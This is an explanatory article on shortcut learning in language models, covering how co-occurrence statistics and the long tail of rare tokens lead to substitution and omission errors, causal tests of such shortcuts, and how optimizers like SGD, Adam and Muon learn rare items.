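# Shortcut learning from co-occurrence: why sequence models pass over rare inputs and fail on atypical cases

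## How sequence models learn which items go together

A sequence model is a machine-learning system that predicts items in an ordered series, most often the words of a text. The best-known kind is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. During training, a sequence model learns detailed statistics about which items appear together, such as forks with knives, cows with grass, and founders with their companies. Much of its apparent knowledge of the world comes from those statistics. They also lead to recurring errors, in which the model gives the usual answer to an unusual case or leaves out a rare item that mattered. Researchers treat such errors as a form of shortcut learning, which means relying on a rule that holds in the training data but differs from the one the designers intended.

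### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens. A common English word is usually one token, while a less common word splits into several. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "preposterous", which might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The models it covers have vocabularies of roughly 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Text in other languages tends to split into smaller pieces than English text does. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, counts 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

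For any stretch of text, the model's output is a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's illustration, the words "So long and thanks for" yield 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To arrive at such numbers, the network first computes a raw score z for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

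p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. A higher score for one token therefore lowers the probability of all the others.

Training needs no human labels, because the text contains the answers. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) explains that the target is the input shifted by one place, so a text of n tokens gives n − 1 predictions to check. The cross-entropy loss measures the error at each position as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. In the example above, the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, if "all" comes next, and 2.53 if "that" does. Training changes the network's internal weights in many small steps so that the average loss falls. Jurafsky and Martin compare the process to a game that Claude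 Shannon described in 1951, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake.

Developers add later stages of training to make models follow instructions and reason, but these stages build on next-token prediction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that this objective has varied little across most major models.

### Inside a transformer

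Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step and a feed-forward step, and each step adds its output to the vector it received.

Attention brings in information from other positions. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". To represent "it" well, the network needs information from "chicken". If the sentence ended in "wide" instead, it would need information from "road". The attention step derives three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by its own key and by the key of each earlier token, which gives one score per position. Softmax turns these scores into weights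 that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. A layer runs several such computations ("heads") in parallel, each with its own learned weights, so different heads can capture different relationships.

The feed-forward step works on each position separately, so it can use information from other tokens only if attention has already brought it to that position. The step expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), sets the negative entries to zero and compresses the result back to the original size. The weights are the same at every position but differ from layer to layer. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into the scores that go into softmax.

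### The long tail of words and facts

Word frequencies in training text are extremely uneven. In a long text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. This pattern is called Zipf's law, after George Kingsley Zipf, although *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws* credits the stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup with perhaps the earliest observation of it. The law is approximate: the most common words are less frequent than it predicts, and frequencies fall more steeply among very rare words. In English, 0.3% of distinct words account for half of all the words in running text, according to figures in *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech*, and the rest form a long tail. Combinations are rarer still. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, most of which seldom or never appear.

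Facts and skills also have a long tail, since a language model learns them mainly from text. Many pages name the capital of France, but very few give the year a particular village school opened. Rarity can greatly reduce accuracy even when rare and common items require the same procedure. A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by McCoy and colleagues with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 scored 50% or more at decoding the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% at every other shift.

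### Measuring co-occurrence

Two items co-occur when they appear in the same sequence or context, such as a sentence or a caption. According to the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics, words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. A reader who knows "hard" and sees "difficult" near the same words, such as "decision" and "steep hill", can infer that the two have similar meanings.

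Raw counts are a poor measure of association, because common words meet constantly by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two items appear together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(x,y) = log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

A pointwise mutual information (PMI) of zero means that two items occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, and a negative value means they do so less often. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* traces the formula to Robert Fano in 1961 and its use for words to Church and Hanks in 1989.

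Suppose that of 10,000 image captions, 400 mention a fork, 300 mention a knife and 240 mention both. If the mentions were independent, we would expect only 12 captions to include both. A knife appears in 3% of all captions but in 60% of those that mention a fork, so it is 20 times as likely given a fork. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio, which is about 3.0 nats with the natural logarithm or 4.3 bits with base 2.

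The example also shows how next-token training produces such associations. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the goal of training as minimizing the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the distribution in the corpus. On captions that include a fork, a model that puts the probability of a knife at 0.03, the overall frequency of knives, has an average loss of 2.12 nats. If it instead predicts 0.6, the share of these captions that also include a knife, the loss drops to 0.67, and no other fixed estimate does better. Training moves the weights toward the lower loss, so the model learns the link between fork and knife without anyone specifying it.

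PMI has a known weakness: it gives very high values to rare items. If two captions mention a samovar and the same two, and no others, mention a sugar loaf, the PMI is 8.5 nats, far above that of fork and knife, on the strength of two captions. Local mutual information (LMI) corrects for this by multiplying the association by the frequency of the pair. Researchers mostly use it to study classifiers, systems that assign a label y to a text, and so write it for a word w and a label:

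LMI(w,y) = p(w,y) log( p(y|w) / p(y) )

The logarithm is PMI written another way. With "knife" in place of the label, fork and knife score 0.024 × 3.0 = 0.072, while samovar and sugar loaf score only 0.0017. Pairs with a high LMI are both frequent and strongly linked, which is why *AmbiFC* (2021), a study of fact-checking data, used LMI to look for telltale phrases in claims.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, applied local mutual information (LMI) to FEVER, a dataset in which a classifier must decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The two-word phrase with the highest LMI for the label "refutes" was "did not". In the training data, 83% of its occurrences carried that label. The figure for "yet to" was higher, at 90%, but its LMI was about half as large because it was rarer. These phrases were associated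 with "refutes" because annotators made false claims by altering true ones, and adding a negation was an easy way to do it.

LMI can make the opposite error and rank a phrase highly just because it is common. In a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to spot contradictions, it ranked "in the" first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) therefore replaces the frequency term with its logarithm, which moves negations back to the top of the ranking.

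### Shortcut learning

A classifier that has learned to answer "refutes" whenever a claim contains "did not" will often be right without checking any facts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the now standard definition of such shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use.

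The definition comes from narrowing down the set of possible rules that connect inputs to outputs. Only some of these rules fit the training data, and fewer also work on new examples from the same distribution, which is what an ordinary test set contains. Both shortcuts and the intended solution pass that test, but only the intended solution still works on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training set. In a small demonstration, a network learned to tell stars from moons in images where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A rule about position therefore fit the training images as well as a rule about shape. The network did very well on new images of the same type, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned positions.

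Real systems have failed in the same way. Image classifiers that recognized cows on grass missed cows on a beach. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and used each hospital's pneumonia rate to help make its predictions. It performed worse on scans from new hospitals.

Researchers had described the phenomenon before 2020, writing about "dataset bias" and about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) connected these terms in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They call a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and they say a shortcut arises when a model bases its decision on such a correlation. Some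 spurious correlations are accidents of data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. Others exist in the world, where waterbirds spend more time near water and forks lie beside knives, so collecting more data will not remove them.

The idea spread from work on images to work on text classifiers. One of the first models studied was BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Geirhos and colleagues cite a test of argument comprehension in which BERT could beat chance by detecting the word "not". Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on the FEVER claims without the evidence, and it still reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the most common label. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a 2022 survey by Du, He and colleagues, lists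 other cues, including word overlap between a question and a passage and the position of the answer.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* formally describes next-token prediction as a series of classification problems in which the labels are the whole vocabulary. A classifier's associations between words and labels therefore become associations between words in a language model. The language model learns these from an enormous body of text, and they are mostly sound, whereas a classifier's shortcuts often come from the quirks of one dataset.

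It is less clear whether larger models do better. Du, He and colleagues report that larger versions of BERT and similar classifiers lose less accuracy on out-of-distribution data. Song and colleagues reviewed larger models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and they cite several studies in which bigger models relied more on shortcuts. The setups differ enough that these findings can both be true. A model that is better at picking up patterns from a prompt will also pick up misleading ones.

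### Rare inputs, atypical cases and the errors they produce

A rare input, such as a recipe that calls for asafoetida, is an item or combination seldom seen in training, whether or not it affects the answer. Models learn rare inputs late because most of their training data consists of common ones.

An atypical case is one in which the usual association points to the wrong answer. If a man pours orange juice on his cereal and someone asks what he put on it, the usual association points to milk. This case is atypical even though all its words are common. A search for rare words would miss it but flag the asafoetida recipe, where the usual associations may work well. Atypical cases are also not always scarce. In the caption example, 160 of the 400 captions with a fork mention no knife, and in FEVER about one in six occurrences of "did not" were in claims that the evidence did not refute.

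One resulting error is gap-filling, in which the model adds an unstated item because it often appears with items in the input. For example, if a girl brushes her teeth in a story, the model's summary might add toothpaste. This is often harmless, because writers leave out what readers will assume.

In substitution, the model gives the expected item although the input shows or implies another. For example, a model retelling a letter about an aunt who takes salt in her coffee may write that she takes sugar. Song and colleagues give an example from work on extracting relations from text. Given a sentence stating that Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99, a model may label him the company's founder instead of a visitor. He did found Microsoft, but the sentence does not express that relation.

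Omission means leaving out something that the input contains and the task requires. For example, a customer books a table for four at eight and adds that one guest cannot eat sesame, but the confirmation for the kitchen gives only the time and the number of guests. Every statement in it is true, so a reader who has not seen the original request cannot notice the error.

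## When relying on co-occurrence is a mistake

Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago". The answer fits a frequent association, because his name often appears near that of the city. The fit alone does not show that the association produced the error. The model may never have learned that he was born in Honolulu, or it may have guessed a large American city. To call the error a co-occurrence shortcut, a researcher has to show four things:

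1. The association exists in the training data.
2. It causally affects the output.
3. The input contains evidence against the usual answer (here the word "born", which asks for something other than the city most linked to Obama).
4. The model could have used that evidence.

### The association exists

Associations are easy to find with access to the training data, but there are too many of them. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in language understanding every simple correlation between a single feature, such as a word, and a label is spurious, because meaning depends on how words combine. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) responded with the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy"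 reverses it. He also used a small artificial grammar to show that single words stop predicting the label only when topics and negations are perfectly balanced, which almost never happens in real text. Picking out the harmful correlations therefore requires knowledge of the task, not just counting.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition that reflects this. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks:

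p(answer | core, spurious) ≠ p(answer | core)

When the model is in use, the two sides are equal, so the spurious part adds no information. By this definition, the same association can be a shortcut in one setting and a reliable cue in another.

### The association affects the output

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues had 32 models from the BERT family, whose training text they could search, fill in blanks in sentences such as "Safari is a product of ___". They considered three crude rules a model might follow: repeat the word from an identical training sentence, choose the word that most often appears with the phrase ("is a product of"), or choose the word that most often appears with the subject ("Safari").

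Retraining the models on altered text was impractical, so the team estimated the effects from existing counts. For the subject rule, they compared the subject's most frequent companion with the runner-up. Apple shares 269 sentences with Safari, for example, and Google 256. The raw count could itself influence the prediction, so they sorted pairs into five bins by count and averaged over the bins:

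P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Here X is whether the word is the top companion, Y is whether the model predicts it, and Z is the bin. The "do" means X is set by intervention rather than observed. The effect is the difference in Y between the two values of X. The team also wrote 194 "anti-patterns", which keep the type of answer but change the relation, such as "Safari was sold to ___". A model that attends only to the subject will give the same answer to the original sentence and its anti-pattern.

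Being the top companion (the subject rule) raised the chance that the base version of BERT would predict an answer by 18.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the phrase rule and 3.0 for identical sentences. A model that always answered correctly would have scored only 0.2 on the subject rule, so the effect is not just due to the top companion often being the right answer. In a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the phrase rule had the larger effect (16.6 points against 5.8). Across 25 retrained copies of BERT, the subject effect averaged 57.7 points for manufacturers but only 1.9 for places of birth. The evidence is therefore weak for place of birth, the relation in the Obama question that opens the paper.

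Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes they measured everything that influences both the counts and the predictions, which nobody can check. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) therefore intervened directly on the training data of OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. They chose facts the model had just learned, replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object in the latest stretch of data, and repeated that stretch of training. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object suppressed the learning completely, but this changed 17% to 44% of the data, compared with less than 5% for the first replacement.

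Co-occurrence is therefore only one cause of what a model learns. This experiment also doesn't show that the model had learned a shortcut, since some of the replaced documents stated the fact itself. Co-occurrence also supports sound knowledge. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) scored how closely a simple linear function could reproduce a relation inside a model. The score correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together (0.82) than with how often either one appeared (0.66 and 0.59).

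Another experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues comes closer to isolating a shortcut. They swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. The retrained model relied less on stereotypes when deciding which of two people "he" or "she" referred to, which the rest of the sentence should determine.

### The input contains evidence against the usual answer

Relying on co-occurrence is easiest to defend when the input doesn't settle the question. In the caption example from the previous section, 60% of captions that mention a fork also mention a knife. Someone who knows only that a caption mentions a fork should always guess that it also mentions a knife, which is right 60% of the time. Varying the guesses to match the 60/40 split would be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Always guessing yes is wrong for every atypical caption, meaning one that mentions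 a fork but no knife, but no other policy does better with the same information.

The case for relying on co-occurrence is weaker if the model may decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and a blank earns nothing. Guessing raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). With a 60% chance of being right, the guess about the knife is worth making if an error loses one point, but not if it loses three. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which encourages models to guess even when a blank would be better for the user.

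Elazar and colleagues make a similar concession. They write that if a model has never seen where the physicist Enrico Fermi was born, a good model should make an educated guess, and his Italian name makes Rome, the correct answer, a reasonable one. They counter that their own test used facts from a database based on Wikipedia, which the models had been trained on in some form. But they also note that a model does not retain everything in its training data. If it has lost a fact, guessing may still be its best option.

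The anti-patterns also mix two kinds of prompt. In "Safari was sold to ___", only the change of relation counts against Apple, and the blank may have no true answer. "Paris is not the capital of ___" explicitly rules out France, so "France", one of the recorded predictions, is much harder to defend as a guess than "Apple".

### The model could have used the evidence

A model can't use evidence in the input if it lacks the knowledge to interpret it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested for this knowledge by asking each question six times. They treated an answer as known if the model gave it every time and as unknown if it never did. When they asked the known questions again with a different prompt, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (learned weights) got 4% to 24% of them wrong. Even a request for factual answers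 could cause an error, as when one model, asked to name a solid with five flat faces, switched from "pentahedron" to "pentagon".

The distinction matters in practice because an added instruction to be accurate corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew, depending on the model and setting, but at most 3.2% of the errors on questions whose answers it did not know. A model that does not know a fact needs an outside source. However, the procedure does not show why a model failed to use what it knew. "Pentagon" is the more familiar word, which suggests an association but does not prove one.

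Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether a model's errors came from associations with the subject by blocking attention from the subject's name and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to such an association. They classified 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) this way for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. These errors rose from 1% of answers about the subjects least viewed on Wikipedia to 14% of answers about the most viewed, while other errors fell from 94% to 34%. Errors about rare subjects thus came mostly from ignorance, and shortcuts mattered more for well-known subjects.

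This method misses some associations. For example, it classifies "Portland" as unassociated when a model gives it as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, even though the phrase "was born in the city of" may have prompted the answer, as in the phrase rule Elazar and colleagues tested. The method also does not establish that the model knew the right answer. Showing that a particular error is a shortcut therefore requires both kinds of test.

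Verbatim memorization is easier to distinguish from a shortcut. A model that has memorized a sentence may fail when the wording changes, whereas a shortcut based on the subject gives the same answer after rewording and can do so even when the question asks about a different relation. Random errors tend to vary when the same question is repeated, but consistency alone doesn't identify a shortcut, since a model that lacks the knowledge may make the same guess every time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) adds a check for this. If an equivalent phrasing produces the correct answer, the model had access to the knowledge. Confidence is a poor guide because models can be certain and wrong, so *HACK* (2025) classifies errors by certainty and knowledge separately.

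### Learning words that go together without learning the fact

The studies above infer what a model knows from its errors. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) instead controlled how models learned new facts. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for an animal, and wrote two sets of training texts. The narrative texts stated each fact directly in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The referencing texts stated each fact indirectly. In an example with real places, London is red, Paris is green, Rome is blue, and the capital of France is green, which implies that the capital is Paris. France appears with all three cities equally often, so a model cannot identify Paris from co-occurrence.

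After further training on one set or the other, Llama 3 8B achieved the following accuracy (in percent):

| Task | Example | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Simple question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reverse question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Indirect reasoning | Which city's famous animal runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 |
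| Two-hop reasoning | Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 |

A model with 70 billion parameters showed the same gap on two-hop questions, at 35.0% and 91.2%. Testing with only the simple question would have missed this problem. Zhang and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct city after "is" and after "is not". Models trained on the narrative texts gave it about the same probability in both cases, so they had learned which words occur together but made little use of the sentence's meaning.

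Two-hop failures are weaker evidence than the negation test because they have other causes. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews work in which models had learned both facts but failed to combine them. In some cases, the model retrieved the linking item, such as the capital, but its later layers did not use it. The referencing texts may have helped partly by giving the models practice at connecting statements.

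Zhang and colleagues reset groups of layers to their earlier weights to locate the new knowledge. Success on simple questions after narrative training depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice performance depended on the lowest third. They proposed two remedies. Rewriting facts in the referencing style raised the smaller model's accuracy on multi-hop questions about real facts from 61.3% to 74.6%. "Active forgetting" keeps the narrative texts but resets the upper two-thirds of the layers after training, then trains again. This raised the same score to 66.2%. Rewriting helped more but would be complicated for ordinary text, and the study did not test either method on training from scratch.

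### Correcting a misspelling

Whether an error meets the four conditions can depend on the task. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) found that models that read text from images often return "problem" when the page says "prbolem". The letters are legible, so the model is overriding evidence, not filling a gap. The correction helps someone searching a pile of notes, but it is a substitution when someone is transcribing a legal document or a historical manuscript, because the task is to record what the page says. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that models corrected some misspellings in historical Uruguayan documents and left others, so a reader cannot assume that the spelling in the output is all original or all modern.

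### Assigning medical codes

Hospitals label patient records with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In one dataset of US hospital records, over 70% of the 26,096 codes occur fewer than 10 times, too few for a model to learn much about each. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability-Biased Attention over Directed Bipartite Graphs for Long-Tail ICD Coding*, use co-occurrence deliberately to help with the rare ones. For each rare code r and common code c, they calculate how often c appears in records that contain r:

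P(c | r) = N(r and c) / N(r)

The model uses this probability to adjust how much information the rare code's representation takes from the common code's. Urea cycle disorder, for instance, often causes acidosis, so information about acidosis can help the model represent the rarer disease. The model still assigns a code by comparing that code's representation with the text of the record.

The method raised macro-F1 from 6.3 to 7.7 on that dataset and from 11.4 to 14.2 on an older one. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each code and averages over all codes, so rare codes count as much as common ones. On the older dataset, a version that linked co-occurring codes in both directions scored 11.8. Restricting the flow to run from common to rare codes raised this to 12.4, adding the probabilities raised it to 13.3, and adding descriptions written by a language model raised it to 14.2. Co-occurrence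 helped, but the scores remain low. The probabilities are also unreliable for very rare codes. If a rare code appears in only one training record, P(c | r) is 1 for every common code in that record, even if the two codes are medically unrelated.

A model can use co-occurrence to interpret the record, but it takes a shortcut if it assigns a code the record doesn't support because the codes that usually appear with it are present. The official US rules, CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), state that accurate coding is impossible without complete documentation, so a plausible guess is not enough. *A General Knowledge Injection Framework for ICD Coding* (2025) shows what such an error might look like. A model wrongly assigned code 272.0 (a cholesterol disorder) while giving weight to unrelated text, though the example does not establish that other codes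 caused the mistake.

A model may even score higher on standard metrics by assigning codes that the record doesn't support. *CoLa-ICD* (2026) points out that billing and administrative requirements influence the codes in these datasets, so the codes may not match the evidence stated in the record. A more direct test would delete the passages that document a rare disease, keep those that mention conditions often found with it, and check whether the model still assigns the code for the disease.

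## Why training learns frequent associations first

A rare input, such as a medical code that appears in fewer than ten records, has almost no effect on the average training loss. Learning it therefore improves the loss very little, and a model can lower the loss a lot without learning it.

### What the average loss rewards

Suppose 1,000 training sequences share the same context. In 990 of them, the next token is A. The other 10 also contain a rare token r, and their next token is B. These 10 sequences are atypical cases as well as rare inputs, because A usually follows this context.

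A model that ignores r cannot tell the two groups apart. Its best prediction is the overall share of each outcome, 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B. The loss is then −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats, on each common case and −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, on each rare one. The average is

0.99 × 0.01005 + 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.056 nats.

A model that starts by giving A and B equal probability has an average loss of 0.693 nats per sequence. Learning that A is common removes 92% of this loss, although it raises the loss on the rare cases from 0.693 to 4.6 nats. Using r perfectly would bring the average loss to zero, so learning r can then remove at most the remaining 0.056 nats.

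The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each change to the weights, has the same imbalance. Each sequence pushes a token's score in proportion to the gap between the token's predicted probability and the right answer (1 if the token came next, 0 if it did not). At the start, 990 sequences push the score of A up by 0.5 and 10 push it down by 0.5, for an average of 0.49. Only ten sequences push on weights that respond only to r, so the push on those weights averages 0.005 over all 1,000 sequences, about a hundredth as much.

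Once the model gives A a probability of 0.99, the pushes on the shared weights cancel out (990 × 0.01 = 10 × 0.99), leaving only the weak signal from r. With enough time, that signal would teach the model to use r, because doing so gives the lowest loss. Always favoring A is therefore a temporary stage, unless training stops too early or the model lacks the capacity to store more.

r competes with every other pattern in the data for the model's capacity. A pattern that lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on 300 of the 1,000 sequences lowers the average loss by 0.15, nearly three times as much as r can. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how a model may learn to predict "peasant" when asked about someone born in 18th-century France, instead of who the person was. It adds that updates from common data often overwrite the few updates that a rare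 fact produces. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark for rare words, a model that treats each word as one token was trained on more text without being made larger, and its performance on the meanings of words it had seen only once fell to chance. The paper suggests limited capacity as the reason.

In real text the imbalance can be far greater than 99 to 1. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the input vector of a token seen once receives at most a hundred-thousandth of the gradient signal (measured in squared gradients) received by that of a token seen about a million times. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that, on average, the more frequent a token was, the earlier models learned it.

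### Gradient descent and Adam

How far rare items fall behind also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same step size, so a weight with a hundredth of the gradient moves a hundredth as far. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients, which removes much of the difference in speed.

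Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, measured the effect on a small version of GPT-2 that they trained on Wikipedia articles. They divided the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about 10% of the text, and tracked the loss of each group. The loss fell in every group with Adam, but barely fell in the rarest groups with SGD.

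A model can do badly on a rare class and still have a low average loss if that class makes up only 1% of the data. But text contains many rare words, which together make up a large share of the data, so SGD's slow learning on them also slowed the fall in its average loss.

To test whether the imbalance was the cause, the team introduced it into image tasks, where the two optimizers usually perform about equally well. They started with MNIST, which has about 5,000 images of each of the ten handwritten digits. They created about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and adding a barcode in the corner. The new classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam progressed on both halves.

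The same thing happened with a standard image network on ImageNet photographs. SGD and Adam performed similarly when all classes were equally common, but SGD fell behind on the rare classes when the frequencies followed Zipf's law. A vision transformer showed the same pattern, as did a linear model with random inputs unrelated to their labels, so the effect does not require a deep network or any real structure in the data.

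In other experiments, the gap remained when gradient descent used the full dataset at every step, so it was not caused by small batches missing the rare classes. Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, behaved much like Adam. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD, as a later section covers. Gradient descent fitted rare and common classes equally fast when all the examples were nearly orthogonal, which let the model learn each one independently, so imbalance alone was not always enough to cause the problem.

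### The mathematics of the gap

Kunstner and colleagues explain the difference with a toy problem in which each class k has its own weight w(k), whose best value is zero. The overall loss is the sum of π(k) w(k)²/2, where π(k) is the frequency of the class. After t steps of gradient descent with step size α, the weight is

w(k, t) = (1 − α π(k))^t w(k, 0).

With a step size of 1, a class that makes up 10% of the data gets halfway to its best value in 7 steps, but a class that makes up 0.1% needs 693. A larger step size speeds up both, but it soon makes the most frequent class unstable. Sign descent avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of the gradient, and a class's frequency affects only the gradient's size. Every class then moves at the same speed, although with a fixed step size the weights may end up oscillating around their best values.

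The team also proved a theorem for a softmax classifier trained in continuous time (infinitely small steps), where all examples of a class are identical and each class has its own input. Under gradient descent, the loss on class k falls as 1/(π(k) t), where π(k) is the class's frequency and t is training time. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on frequency.

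Gradient descent learns rare classes more slowly because each class's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its frequency, π(k), and shrinks as the model improves. For class k, let z be the lead of the correct class's score over the other scores. Once z is large, the loss and its gradient are both roughly proportional to e^(−z), so z grows at a rate proportional to π(k) e^(−z). It follows that e^z is proportional to π(k) t, where t is training time, and the loss is proportional to 1/(π(k) t). A class that is 100 times rarer therefore takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, z grows at a constant speed for every class.

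Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is oversimplified and favors sign descent. In their theorem, the loss on every class falls from the start, but in practice the loss on rare classes often rises first, as it does in the example with r. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues repeated the experiment on Wikipedia text in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) and tracked the rarest 5% of tokens. The loss on these tokens rose throughout the run with SGD, but rose sharply and then fell with AdamW, a common version of Adam.

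The large handicap that these studies found under SGD therefore does not describe well how today's language models learn, because Adam removes much of it. More recent work has looked at what remains.

### What newer work adds

Imbalance may not fully explain the gap between Adam and SGD. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on human DNA with a vocabulary of only five tokens, most of them about equally common. SGD still ended with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's. They also revisited the imbalanced ImageNet task with a more modern vision transformer and a limit on the size of gradients. These changes shrank the gap by about 93%, though the class imbalance was the same as before.

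How far rare tokens fall behind depends on batch size as well as on how skewed the vocabulary is. In *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025), SGD with small batches performed well despite the usual imbalance of text. With large batches it did worse than Adam on all tokens, and the gap was widest on rare ones. This is consistent with the original claim by Kunstner and colleagues, who did not present imbalance as the only cause of Adam's advantage.

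Adam itself can also cause training to settle on a probability below a rare token's true frequency, and a lower learning rate does not correct this. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, points out that a rare token's score gets a small push down at most steps and a large push up when the token appears. Adam's estimate of the gradient size is highest just after an appearance, so Adam shrinks the upward push more than the later downward ones.

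The size of the error depends largely on the ratio

κ = (1 − β₂) / (qB),

where q is the token's frequency, B is the number of tokens in a batch, and β₂ controls how slowly Adam's estimate fades. In a simplified case where the token appears at regular intervals, it ends up with 77% of its true probability when κ is 1 and about 3% when κ is 10. Kar also trained a small language model on synthetic text. Tokens that appeared less than once in 20 batches received, on average, about 7% of their actual frequency with β₂ at 0.95, and about 94% with β₂ at 0.999. Large-scale pretraining uses millions of tokens per batch, so only extremely rare tokens would be at risk there. Later training on small batches could affect many more. Nobody has yet shown how much this matters in large models.

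Some developers now use Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole and gives all directions in an update about equal strength. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Muon with Adam and SGD on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. All three optimizers learned facts about the frequent people almost perfectly. On rare people, Muon did clearly better than Adam, and Adam did better than SGD.

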